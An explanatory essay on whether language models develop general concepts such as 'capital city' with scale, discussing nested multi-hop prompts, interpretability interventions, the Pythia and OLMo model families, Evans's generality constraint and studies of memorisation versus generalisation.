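# How abstract concepts emerge in language models as they scale

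## Language models, model size and factual completion

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and people use it to answer questions, write code and hold conversations. Given the words "The capital of France is", even a fairly small model will usually continue with "Paris". "France", "capital" and "Paris" appear near one another in an enormous number of sentences, so a stored link between those words would be enough to produce the answer. It is therefore hard to tell from this answer whether the model contains anything that corresponds to capitals in general.

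A prompt is the text that a user supplies for the model to continue. The prompt "The capital of the country whose national anthem is 'Lijepa naša domovino' is" names neither Croatia nor any city, but the song is Croatia's anthem, so the answer is Zagreb. The natural way to reach that answer is to identify the country and then apply the same capital-of relation that takes France to Paris. A model that does this has something closer to a concept, which is a general idea, such as country or capital, that it can apply to cases it has not memorised. If a model correctly completes "The capital of Croatia is" and names the country with that anthem, but gets the combined prompt wrong, then it holds both facts and does not combine them.

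In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) built 45,595 nested prompts from Wikidata, a public database of facts. One asks for the capital of the country whose anthem is "Fatshe leno la rona" (Gaborone, the capital of Botswana). Another asks for the anthem of the country whose capital is Zagreb. The researchers call these two-hop prompts because they need two facts, while a one-hop prompt needs only one. The unnamed entity that links the two facts, such as Croatia in the second example, is the bridge entity.

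A correct answer to a nested prompt still does not prove that a model has a general ability. Encyclopaedia entries on Croatia tend to list the anthem and the capital close together, so a model could have learned to link the song directly to the city. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues treat such links and lucky guesses at frequent answers as major difficulties for this kind of test. The nested prompt is still a better test than asking for the capital of France, because a model is much less likely to have a direct link between the song and the city than between France and Paris.

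### How a model produces the next word

The basic routine has changed little since 2018, as Chang and Bergen (2024), in *Language Model Behavior*, explain. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually somewhere between 30,000 and 250,000. For any text that it receives, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

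P(token) = exp(score of that token) / sum of exp(score) over the whole vocabulary

To take invented numbers, a model might assign a probability of 0.6 to "Paris" after "The capital of France is", 0.05 to "the" (as in "the city of Paris") and almost nothing to "banana". A decoding procedure then adds one token to the text and runs the model again. Greedy selection always picks the most probable token, while sampling picks one at random, with more probable tokens coming up more often. If a city's name is several tokens long, the probability of the whole name is the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. A researcher with access to these probabilities can see how close a model came to producing "Zagreb" even when another word was more probable.

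The scores depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Small models have around a hundred million parameters and large ones have hundreds of billions. The parameters are close to random before training. Training repeatedly compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next in the text, then shifts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody enters a table of capitals, so anything in the model that corresponds to "capital" is there because it helped to predict text.

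### From "France" to "Paris"

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. It represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The list that a model holds for a token at a given layer is a hidden state. A layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, for example from the word "France" to a later word. The feed-forward block, also called an MLP, then works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to what was already there:

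hidden state after the layer = hidden state before it + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, the model computes its scores for the next token from the hidden state at the final position. In "The capital of France is", the final position holds the word "is". The model therefore has to move information about France there from an earlier position and, at some point, convert it into information about Paris.

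Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, traced this process in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 117 million parameters and 12 layers. They put 15 countries into 15 templates, such as "As we all know, the capital of X is", which gave 225 prompts. At each layer they converted the hidden state at the final position into word probabilities, as though the model had to answer at that point. The country's name became noticeable in layer 9 (counting from 0), and the capital overtook it in layer 10. Two attention heads, which are separate units inside the attention part of a layer, attended mainly to the country's name and did most of the copying to the final position. Feed-forward blocks then made the country stand out from the other information there, and a late block pushed the hidden state towards the capital. Lv and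 colleagues liken this to a function, get_capital(X), with the country as X. However, one of the two heads can also turn some countries into their capitals by itself. The paper reports broadly the same steps in other models, up to Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters.

This experiment cannot establish whether a model with 117 million parameters has a general capital-of relation. The model had presumably been trained on text that paired all 15 countries with their capitals, and a mechanism that looks up stored pairs could pass through the same stages as one that applies a general relation. The experiment does illustrate the steps that a nested prompt requires. The model must first arrive at Croatia in its hidden states, and only later layers can use Croatia to arrive at Zagreb.

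### Tools for looking inside

Researchers use probes, among other basic tools, to find out what hidden states contain. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a property from hidden states, such as whether a name belongs to a country or a city. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a probe alone does not establish that the model uses the property.

A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that splits a hidden state into a few active features, out of thousands or more. Ideally each feature has one readable meaning, such as "Texas", but *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that many features may be illusory or play no part in the model's answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, counts a feature as scientifically useful only when a causal test supports its label.

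An intervention is such a test. The researcher changes a hidden state while the model is running and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from their employer, Anthropic. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Using a method related to the sparse autoencoder, they found features for Texas that were active between the prompt and the answer. When they suppressed these and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

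This is good evidence that the answer depends on an intermediate step representing the state, but only for this prompt. Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut operating alongside the two-step route, and they say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Any intervention may also activate a pathway that is dormant in an ordinary run. *Position* (2026), an audit of causal claims in this field, lists the absence of such pathways among the method's assumptions.

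### Why families of models matter

Testing whether concepts appear with scale requires comparing models, but most pairs of models differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. Scale covers the number of parameters, the amount of training text (counted in tokens) and the computation used for training, which tend to rise together. Chang and Bergen note that, for the best use of a given amount of computation, the number of training tokens should grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If a company's large model names Zagreb as the capital of Croatia and its small one does not, the extra parameters may be the reason, but the large model may also have been trained on more text about Croatia, or had different training afterwards. Companies often publish neither the sizes of their models nor the training data, so outsiders cannot tell which of these explains the difference.

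Pythia is a family of models built to remove this confusion. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same public text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens each. For every model, they also released 154 checkpoints, which are copies saved during training: one from before training began, ten from the first 512 steps, and then one for every 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens. Researchers can therefore check at what model size and at what point in training an ability appears, and look up the text the model had seen by then.

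In one case study, Biderman and colleagues found that about 45% of the way through training, models with 2.8 billion parameters or more began to do better on tasks whose terms were frequent in the training text. Earlier checkpoints did not show this correlation, and it was largely absent from the smaller models. Finding the pattern required models of several sizes, many checkpoints and the training text itself.

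Even in Pythia, however, "size" is not a single dial.

| Pythia model (parameters) | Layers | Numbers in each hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 6 | 512 |
| 160 million | 12 | 768 |
| 410 million | 24 | 1,024 |
| 1 billion | 16 | 2,048 |
| 1.4 billion | 24 | 2,048 |
| 2.8 billion | 32 | 2,560 |
| 6.9 billion | 32 | 4,096 |
| 12 billion | 36 | 5,120 |

The 1-billion-parameter model has fewer layers than the 410-million-parameter model, but its hidden states are twice as long. The number of layers could well matter separately from the number of parameters for nested prompts, where the model needs one fact before it can look up the next.

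Pythia is also small and lightly trained by current standards. The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, are just as open but come from larger training runs. OLMo-2's sizes include 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) uses ten checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model and reports that the main stage of the model's training used about 4 trillion tokens. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released models with 7 and 32 billion parameters in *Olmo 3*, along with all the data and intermediate checkpoints. These two models are less closely matched than Pythia's, since they were trained on somewhat different amounts of text.

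Researchers often combine model families. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses three sizes each of OLMo-2 and Pythia, with about 20 checkpoints per model. It leaves out the Pythia models below 410 million parameters because they performed too poorly, a problem that can make the smallest models hard to study.

Many other models are "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download the finished parameters but the training data stay private. Researchers can run probes and interventions on these models, but cannot check whether the song and "Zagreb" ever appeared together in the training text. With commercial models, outsiders usually cannot examine the hidden states either. Yet the commercial models are the strongest, and a study restricted to Pythia would reveal little about what the largest models can do. The cleanest comparisons therefore involve fairly modest models, while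 the evidence about the most capable ones consists mostly of their answers.

### Answering at once and writing out the steps

A zero-shot prompt contains only the question. A few-shot prompt first gives solved examples, such as "The capital of the country whose national anthem is 'La Marseillaise' is Paris", and then asks about Croatia. The examples do not change the model's parameters, but they show it what form the answer should take, here just the name of a city. A wrong zero-shot answer may mean only that the model continued the sentence in some other reasonable way.

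Results also depend on how much the model may write before it answers. If it has room, it can write that the anthem belongs to Croatia and then that the capital of Croatia is Zagreb. Once it has written "Croatia", the rest is a one-hop prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) makes this point about questions on years of birth and shows how large the difference between one-hop and two-hop prompts can be. Every model could repeat a person's birth year at least 99% of the time when the prompt stated it directly. But when the prompt gave somebody else's birth year and said the person was born in the same year, no model reliably beat a one-in-three guess. The largest of these models had 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens.

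Most tests with nested prompts require an immediate answer, so the model must find the bridge entity and use it internally, without first writing it out. Failing this demanding test does not show that a model lacks the concept of a capital. If the model can write out both steps correctly for a country that was rare in its training data, it is still applying the capital-of relation, even though it failed to combine the two facts in its hidden states alone.

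The requirement is easy to enforce for a model like Pythia. The researcher ends the prompt in "is" and reads the probabilities for what comes next. Newer models often reason in writing even when told not to. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open-weight models not to show any working "under any circumstances" on grade-school mathematics, and the models still gave long answers a third of the time. Giving the models five solved examples worked much better, cutting the share of long answers on the same benchmark from 43.7% to 4.0%. The most reliable method was to write the start of the answer for the model and stop the model a few words later.

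The difference between asking for a direct answer and forcing one matters for any claim about what a model can do unaided. Ariel and colleagues found that telling Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, to reason step by step raised its score on competition mathematics by only 2.7 percentage points compared with asking for a direct answer, but by 16.0 points compared with forcing one. Mathematics is not factual recall, but writing out intermediate steps would also inflate a model's score on nested prompts, since it could name Croatia in passing and still be credited with an immediate answer.

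The flagship models of three leading developers no longer allow users to switch reasoning off. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) sought immediate answers from one such model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. He gave it 20 solved examples, started its reply for it and marked any response that contained reasoning as wrong. Adding a meaningless count from 1 to 300 after the question raised the model's accuracy on two-hop questions from 46% to 60%. The count contains no facts about the question, but it gives the model more positions at which to compute before it answers.

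## What it would take to have the concept of a capital city

Scores on nested prompts are evidence about concepts only if it is clear how a model with the concept of a capital city would behave differently from one without it. "Having the concept" covers at least four things, and a model could have some without the others.

The simplest way a model could represent capital cities is as a set of pairs, such as France with Paris and Croatia with Zagreb, with each pair stored independently of the others.

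A model may also have a category, such as city or country. Categories are easiest to see in a model's mistakes. Suppose a model has to complete "The capital of Burkina Faso is" and does not know that the answer is Ouagadougou. A model with the category of city will probably name another city, such as Accra, while one without it might just as easily name a river or a president.

Capital-of is a relation that maps each country to its capital. In the lecture *Understanding Emergent Structure in Large Language Models*, Pavlick (2024) contrasts two ways a model could arrive at "Warsaw". It could rely on associations between that word and words like "capital" and "Poland", or it could apply a function f, where f(France) = Paris and f(Poland) = Warsaw.

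The capital-of function differs from one like doubling, which people can apply to a number they have never seen because a rule gives the answer. No rule leads from "Burkina Faso" to "Ouagadougou", so a model must have learned that fact. A general capital-of relation is therefore a single procedure for recalling learned capitals, whatever the country, and not a way to work out unknown ones. It makes a fact learned in one form available in others. If the training text mentioned "Burkina Faso's seat of government, Ouagadougou" but never called the city a capital, a model with the relation could still complete "The capital of Burkina Faso is".

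Finally, a model may be able to apply the relation to a country however the prompt describes it, whether by its anthem, its currency or a novelist born there. A model that could do this for any description would answer every nested prompt correctly, as long as it knew which country was being described and what that country's capital was.

| What the model has | What its completions should look like | Where it should fail |
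|---|---|---|
| Stored pairs | Correct for countries and wordings that are common in the training text | Rare pairs, unfamiliar wordings, most nested prompts |
| Category | Wrong answers are still cities | Choosing the right city |
| Relation | Correct in any wording, including for facts learned in another form | Countries that the prompt describes without naming |
| Combination | Correct for any description of a country | Only where the model lacks one of the facts |

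Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, divide machine understanding in a similar way, into three levels. The first consists of internal features that each unify many descriptions of one thing, the second of facts that connect these features, and the third of a general mechanism that replaces a collection of memorised facts. A method for adding numbers could replace a memorised list of sums, but a model has to memorise the 200 or so facts about capitals. It can share across countries only its way of looking those facts up and using them.

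### Hard cases

A model that has memorised every country's capital would complete "The capital of X is" correctly for all 200 or so countries. Whether it has the relation between country and capital depends on how it stores and reads this table of pairs, even though in mathematics the table alone already counts as a function.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses the philosopher Martin Davies's distinction between two ways a network can produce its answers. A network that has only memorised uses a separate process to get from each input to its output. The other kind passes all inputs with related meanings through one shared component, which Davies calls a causal common factor. The two networks might behave identically, but researchers can tell them apart by intervening on them. Changing the shared component changes every answer that depends on it, while changing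 one of the separate processes changes only one answer.

Davies defines this sharing relative to a particular pattern, and Budding's main examples concern one fact in many wordings, such as the different ways of saying where the Eiffel Tower is. A model could use one component for every question about France's capital and another, unrelated component for every question about Croatia's. Its stored pairs would then be robust to rewording, but it would have no capital-of relation. To have that relation, it would have to use the same component for different countries. Budding relies on evidence from edits to single facts, which does not settle whether models have the relation.

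In most countries the capital is also the largest city, so a model that had learned only "largest city of" would be right about France, Japan and Egypt. It would be wrong about Australia, where Sydney is the largest city and Canberra is the capital. A model could therefore score well across all countries despite having learned the wrong relation. Even the answer "Canberra" is weak evidence by itself, because people so often write that the capital is Canberra and not Sydney that the model could have memorized it. A harder test would ask for both the capital and the largest city of the country that hosted the 1956 Summer Olympics. The host city was Melbourne, so a model that relied on associations might wrongly answer "Melbourne" to both questions.

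The same ambiguity affects evidence from inside a model. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. That evidence alone would also fit a feature for bridges or for famous landmarks. Anthropic's researchers also checked that the feature was most strongly active only for this bridge, and that amplifying it made the model steer unrelated conversations back to the bridge. A supposed "capital" feature would need the same checks, and it should not be strongly active for Sydney, Istanbul or New York.

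Brazil moved its capital from Rio de Janeiro to Brasília in 1960, and its largest city is São Paulo. If a model named São Paulo as the current capital, that would suggest it doesn't distinguish a country's capital from its largest city. "Rio de Janeiro" would suggest that it has learned an outdated fact or tends to produce famous names. The prompt "In 1950, the capital of Brazil was" requires a relation that depends on the date as well as the country. A model that answered "Brasília" might still have a capital-of relation, but a cruder one than most people have.

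It is unclear which city a model should name as the capital of Bolivia. A country's official capital is usually also its seat of government, but Bolivia's constitution names Sucre as the capital, while the president and the legislature work in La Paz. A test that accepts only one city will mark a reasonable answer wrong. It would be more useful to test whether the model gives Sucre for "the constitutional capital" and La Paz for "the seat of government". Researchers could also check for consistency, which doesn't require deciding which city is right. A model that answers "La Paz" when asked for the capital of Bolivia should also answer "La Paz" when asked for the capital of the country where Che Guevara died.

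A model cannot rely on stored pairs when the country is invented, but the researcher has to supply the facts. "The capital of Tervania is" has no correct completion, and a plausible city name would show only that the model has the category. If the prompt first states that the capital of Tervania is Keld, the model can copy the name, and Pavlick reports that models use different mechanisms to copy an answer from the prompt and to recall it. A better prompt would state that Tervania's parliament and ministries are in Keld and that its largest city is Port Asha, and then ask for the capital. To prefer Keld for the right reason, a model must connect capitals with government. A model could retrieve every real capital and still fail this test, and its category "capital" would then be little more than a list of members.

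### The generality constraint

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a more demanding standard for having a concept, called the generality constraint. Under this constraint, anyone who can think "a is F" and "b is G" must also be able to think "a is G". For example, anyone who can think that Sydney is a port and that Paris is a national capital must be able to think that Sydney is a national capital. That thought is false, but a person must be able to think it to reject it.

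Clapp and Duhau, in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, quote Evans's description of a thought as lying at the intersection of two series. "Canberra is a capital" belongs to one series with "Paris is a capital" and "Zagreb is a capital", and to another with "Canberra is inland" and "Canberra is small". They argue that Evans's wording leaves open what counts as an ability, what it is to entertain a thought, and how many substitutions a thinker must be able to make. The answers to all three questions affect what a completion test can show.

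Whether a model is "able" to combine the two facts depends on which conditions one allows. It might succeed only after 20 solved examples, or only with a meaningless count after the question, like the one that helped Gemini 3 Pro. On the reading that Clapp and Duhau attribute to the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, a creature must be able to think the thought independently of any particular stimulus. A model that succeeds with one wording but fails with a paraphrase would not meet this requirement.

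Entertaining a thought is harder to test. Evans held that it requires knowing what it would be for the thought to be true. Ordinary completion tests give credit only for true answers, so they don't show whether a model can handle the false thought that Sydney is Australia's capital. A better test is a prompt such as "If Sydney were the capital of Australia, the national parliament would probably meet in". Completing it with "Sydney" would show that the model can draw one consequence from the false claim. That is some evidence that it can entertain the thought, but much less than Evans required.

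Completion tests are much better suited to measuring the range of substitutions. Researchers can try hundreds of countries with many descriptions of each and report how often the model succeeds. Demanding a perfect score would be a mistake, because Evans himself excluded combinations that make no sense and allowed that the constraint might be an ideal "to which our actual system of thoughts only approximately conforms". *The generality of particular thought* (2010) also argues for a weaker version of the constraint. However, Clapp and Duhau warn that a version weak in all three respects may be trivial. For example, almost any language model can make one substitution in one favourable wording.

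Even a perfect score over a wide range would not show how the model produced it. Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. A speaker could have learned 100 separate sentences, or 20 words that combine, and would use the language the same either way. But if the language gained an eleventh name, a speaker who had learned the words would understand ten new sentences at once, while one who had learned whole sentences would have to learn each new one separately. Tests with invented countries rely on this difference, but for familiar countries, researchers have to look inside the model.

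### Two senses of "abstract"

"Country" and "capital" are abstract in the sense that each covers many instances. "Justice" is abstract in another sense, since nobody can see or touch it. In *On abstraction*, Bolognesi, Burgers and Caselli (2020) treat these as separate scales: one from specific ("rocking chair") to general ("furniture"), and one from concrete ("banana") to intangible ("justice"). According to *Specificity ratings for Italian data*, cognitive scientists usually use "abstraction" to mean detachment from perception, while computer scientists tend to mean detachment from particular instances.

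The question about capitals is whether a model's concept generalizes across instances. The two senses of "abstract" overlap a little here, because being a capital is a legal and political status, and you can't tell which of Canberra and Sydney has it by looking at them. But a model can apply "capital" to new countries whether or not it associates the word with the same things people do.

We need to keep these senses apart because a prominent result about words for intangible things could easily be mistaken for evidence that concepts do not improve with scale. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties, situations or associations for each, repeating an experiment that psychologists had run with people. They sorted the answers into four types: sensory and motor experience, emotions and internal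 states, social life, and verbal association. For each type, they correlated the models' pattern across the nouns with the human pattern, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

The best model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, averaged 0.375 across the four types, compared with an estimated agreement of about 0.97 between two groups of people. Size made no consistent difference. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters scored 0.373, above two leading commercial models, GPT-5.4 (0.301) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.264). In the Gemma 3 family, the score was 0.270 at 4 billion parameters, 0.292 at 12 billion and 0.196 at 27 billion. The models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer answers about emotions and internal states. A second experiment, with different words and categories, gave a similar result, with the best model reaching 0.37, against 0.92 between groups of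 people.

This is good evidence that scale alone does not make models describe such words as people do. But the listing task has no correct answers, and it measures how closely models resemble people. A model that connects "justice" with "court" where a person would mention anger might still recognise an injustice in a new case. The experiment does not test that ability, or whether a model can apply "capital" to an unfamiliar country.

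The flat result also depends on the task. Chlapanis and colleagues gave the same models 751 nouns and asked how strongly each related to 14 named dimensions, such as colour, emotion and morality. The Gemma 3 models' agreement with people rose from 0.297 at 4 billion parameters to 0.559 at 12 billion and 0.706 at 27 billion. Much of the gain came from the sensory dimensions. The best model of any family reached 0.76, compared with an estimated human ceiling of about 0.87. The larger models evidently had information that they did not use in the same way when they listed properties freely.

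Another limitation is that even the smallest models had 4 billion parameters, making them larger than six of the eight Pythia models. If a general concept of a capital first appears at 1 billion parameters, all 21 models could already have had it.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that concepts such as capital emerge with scale rests on an argument with five premises:

1. Some nested prompts have answers that a model cannot give from memory.
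2. Models that answer these prompts correctly do so by resolving the inner description, for example by identifying Croatia from its anthem.
3. They do this with parts that they reuse across facts, such as one capital-of relation for all countries.
4. Smaller models lack this ability.
5. The difference in size explains why they lack it.

If all five are true, larger models have a general relation that they can combine with new descriptions, and they have it because they are larger.

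Simple arithmetic suggests that a model may not be able to answer every prompt from memory. Suppose there are 200 countries, each with 20 possible descriptions and 20 other facts, such as its capital and its currency. That makes 4,000 descriptions and 4,000 facts, or 8,000 links in all. Pairing every description of a country with every fact about it gives 80,000 nested prompts. The training text is unlikely to connect all 80,000 pairs directly, but it certainly connects some, and researchers have to establish which ones.

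A model may be able to use a shortcut even when the prompt is missing from its training text. For example, "Lijepa naša domovino" is in Croatian, and texts containing Croatian words often mention Zagreb, so a model could go from the language to the city without identifying the country. A model may also use a shortcut alongside reasoning through the bridge entity, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did in the Dallas example. To show that a model resolves the description, researchers need evidence that its answer depends on the bridge entity.

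Even if there is evidence that the model has identified Croatia, it may then use a link to Zagreb that has nothing in common with its link from Botswana to Gaborone. It would then be combining facts without having a general capital-of relation. An argument that the model has the concept therefore needs a separate premise that it reuses the same relation across countries. Correct completions for familiar countries cannot establish this premise, because the model could produce them using a separate link for each country.

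A small model may fail a nested prompt for reasons other than lacking the concept. It may not have stored one of the facts, or the prompt's format may be unfamiliar. It may also identify Croatia in such a late layer that none remain for looking up Zagreb, in which case it has the relation but cannot use it. The concept also may not appear at a single size. A small model could have the category and many stored pairs, a larger one the relation, and a still larger one the ability to combine the relation with any description.

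It is also unclear why larger models should be better at reusing facts. Learning 8,000 links takes less storage than learning 80,000, so small models, which have the least storage, would seem to benefit most from reuse. If they fail to reuse facts, a lack of storage is not an obvious explanation. They may have too few layers, or they may have learned too few of the individual facts. The Pythia models offer one way to test this, because the 410-million-parameter model has more layers than the 1-billion-parameter model. If the smaller model were more reliable at combining facts it had learned, the number of layers would be a better explanation than the number of parameters.

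## Memorisation, shortcuts and generalisation

Nearly any language model will complete "The capital of Peru is" with "Lima". A model could produce this word in at least four ways, only one of which involves a general concept of a capital.

In verbatim recall, the model continues a string of words it saw in training. The sentence "The capital of Peru is Lima" appears in many quizzes and geography pages, so a model can reproduce it as it would a line from a song.

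A stored association is a link between particular things, here Peru, "capital" and Lima, that still works when the wording changes. A model with this link will also complete "Peru's capital city is called" with "Lima", but the link doesn't help it name the capitals of other countries.

Frequency-based guessing relies on which words are common. Lima is probably the city mentioned most often in texts about Peru, so a model that always gave a country's most-mentioned city as its capital would be right about Peru but wrong about Canada. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024) cites earlier findings that models sometimes give Canada's capital as Toronto because "Toronto" and "Canada" often appear together.

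Generalisation means applying a relation or category learned from some cases to new ones. A model with a general capital-of relation could answer "Lima" when asked for Peru's capital, even if its training text had described the city only as Peru's seat of government. But any large collection of real text also calls Lima the capital, so this prompt can't show whether a model generalises.

These routes can operate together, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin" partly by first identifying Texas and partly through a shortcut. The boundaries between them are also unclear. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, defines memorisation roughly as learning with little generalisation, and notes that nobody has drawn a clear line between the two.

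Researchers can still separate some of the routes by changing the prompt. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, treat an answer as a guess if it is the right type of thing, such as a city, but changes when the prompt is paraphrased. To study heuristics, which are rules of thumb based on surface cues, they invented people. A model cannot have memorised where an invented person with a Korean-sounding name lives, so a confident answer of "South Korea" must come from a cue such as the name. They count an answer as exact recall only if it is correct, consistent across paraphrases, free of such cues and about a subject popular enough for the model to have memorised the fact.

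They then looked at 1,209 facts that earlier research had treated as known to GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with about 1.5 billion parameters. They estimated that 510 of the correct answers probably relied on heuristics, and that 365 concerned subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised them. The estimate is rough because it uses Wikipedia page visits to approximate how often a subject appeared in training. Even so, a standard set of "known facts" evidently contained many that the model may not have known. None of these tests can detect a general concept, because a model with a separate link for each country and a model with one capital-of relation for all countries would both pass as exact recall.

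### Larger models store more

Suppose a small model names 60 of the world's capitals and a large one names 190. The large model may have a better concept of a capital, or it may only have stored 130 more links between countries and capitals. Nested prompts have the same ambiguity, since a larger model is more likely to have stored a direct link between an anthem and a city.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much room there is. They trained small transformers on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns, so that a model could improve its predictions only by memorising. They defined the amount memorised as a saving:

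bits memorised = bits needed to write down the data − bits needed with the model's help

As they added data, this quantity rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

At that rate, capitals take up almost no space. Picking one city out of 10,000 takes about 13 bits, so 200 capitals need some 2,700 bits, or about 740 parameters. Even a separate stored answer for each of the 80,000 nested prompts in the earlier example would need only about 300,000 parameters, less than half of 1% of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. This is a rough calculation, because Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models of no more than 20 million parameters, and a real model has much else to store. But every Pythia model is large enough to hold the answers. Whether it does hold them depends on how often the training text repeats them and on what else the model has to store.

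In *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues trained models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters and counted a token as memorised if the model's top prediction matched the training text. Larger models needed fewer passes through the text to memorise 90% of it. To measure forgetting, the researchers trained a model once on a batch of new text, returned to the usual training text and tracked how much of the batch the model still predicted correctly. This share dropped quickly and then levelled off, at a higher value in larger models.

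Neither result measures memory alone. A model can correctly predict the next word of a passage it has never seen, and better models do so more often. Some of what the larger models "remembered" from the batch must have been words they would have predicted anyway.

A stricter test gives a model 32 tokens of its training text and checks whether it reproduces the next 32 exactly. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, ran this test on 20 models from six families, including Pythia and OLMo. The share of passages a model could reproduce rose steadily with size within each family, but differed by up to a factor of 100 between families, which the researchers attribute largely to the training text. Most of what the Pythia models reproduced was code and other highly structured text. Ordinary prose made up 5.5% of the memorised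 passages at 1 billion parameters and 8.6% at 12 billion.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) divides exact reproduction into recitation of text that appeared many times in training and recollection of text that was rare. "The capital of Peru is Lima" would be recitation, while a sentence from the only article about some island's former capital would be recollection. A model may also reproduce a passage exactly without having memorised it. When Morris and colleagues trained models on large amounts of text without duplicates, the models reproduced passages from training no more often than passages they had never seen.

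Adding training text can have the opposite effect on memorisation to adding parameters. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with chosen passages inserted up to 256 times each. How well a model memorised a passage depended on the passage's frequency relative to the whole text, so one that appeared once was easier to memorise from the smaller collection. Extra text probably doesn't make famous capitals harder to memorise, since five times as much text will mention Lima about five times as often.

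Differences in training settings can also distort comparisons between model sizes. *TRAP* (2026), a study of how models memorise private information, compared Pythia models of up to 1 billion parameters. When all sizes were trained with the same recipe, size mostly affected how fast the models memorised. In another comparison, the largest model appeared to memorise less than the smallest, but it was trained with a ten times lower learning rate, which controls how far each training step shifts the parameters.

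### Can a model be too big to generalise?

More capacity to memorise might even make a model less likely to learn general rules. Barron and White (2025) tested this in *Too Big to Think* with four very small transformers that read and write one character at a time. The smallest had between 1,500 and 2,000 parameters, the next two had roughly 5,000 and 20,000, and the largest had 10.6 million. One task consisted of 50 sentences of the form "Capital of X is Y". The other was single-digit addition and subtraction, with four problems left out of training: 5+7, 7+5, 5−7 and 7−5.

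The smallest model scored 8.2% on the capitals, and the other three scored 100%. But the smallest model solved the arithmetic problems missing from training in all 40 attempts, while the others solved them in none, although they answered every training problem correctly. Barron and White conclude that a model without room to memorise has to find the underlying structure, while one with plenty of room tends not to.

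The evidence for this trade-off is thin. It comes from four missing problems and a single model, which the researchers chose because it was the smallest that could learn the arithmetic. That model hadn't learned to add in general. On problems with numbers up to 19, excluding those with only single digits, it scored 0% for addition and 4.75% for subtraction. Barron and White describe its success as narrow extrapolation. When they trained the models on both tasks together, none solved a missing problem. The smallest model did worst, falling to 2% on capitals and below 40% on both kinds of arithmetic.

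The capital-city task also did not test for a concept. The researchers tested the models on the same 50 sentences they had trained them on, so a score of 100% shows only that a model memorised them all. No sentence was left out of training as 5+7 was, and leaving one out would not have helped, because capitals follow no rule that a model could use to work out the missing one.

In a similar experiment, larger models did learn the rule. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock, and held out half the problems for testing. The smallest models learned nothing useful. Somewhat larger ones solved the unseen problems as soon as they mastered the training problems. Still larger ones first memorised the training problems and solved the unseen ones only later, a delay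 known as grokking.

Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising and generalising. They estimated the time needed to memorise random answers, measured in passes through the data, as

memorisation time ≈ 12 × exp(11.1 × f)

where f is the amount of information in the data divided by the model's capacity. If the data would fill 40% of a model's capacity, memorising takes about 1,000 passes. Doubling the size of the model halves f and cuts this to about 110. The time needed to learn the rule also fell as models grew, but less steeply, so in large models memorisation came first. For the largest sets of problems, no model size that they tried memorised first in every run. Extra size therefore changed the order in which the models learned, and did not prevent them from finding the rule.

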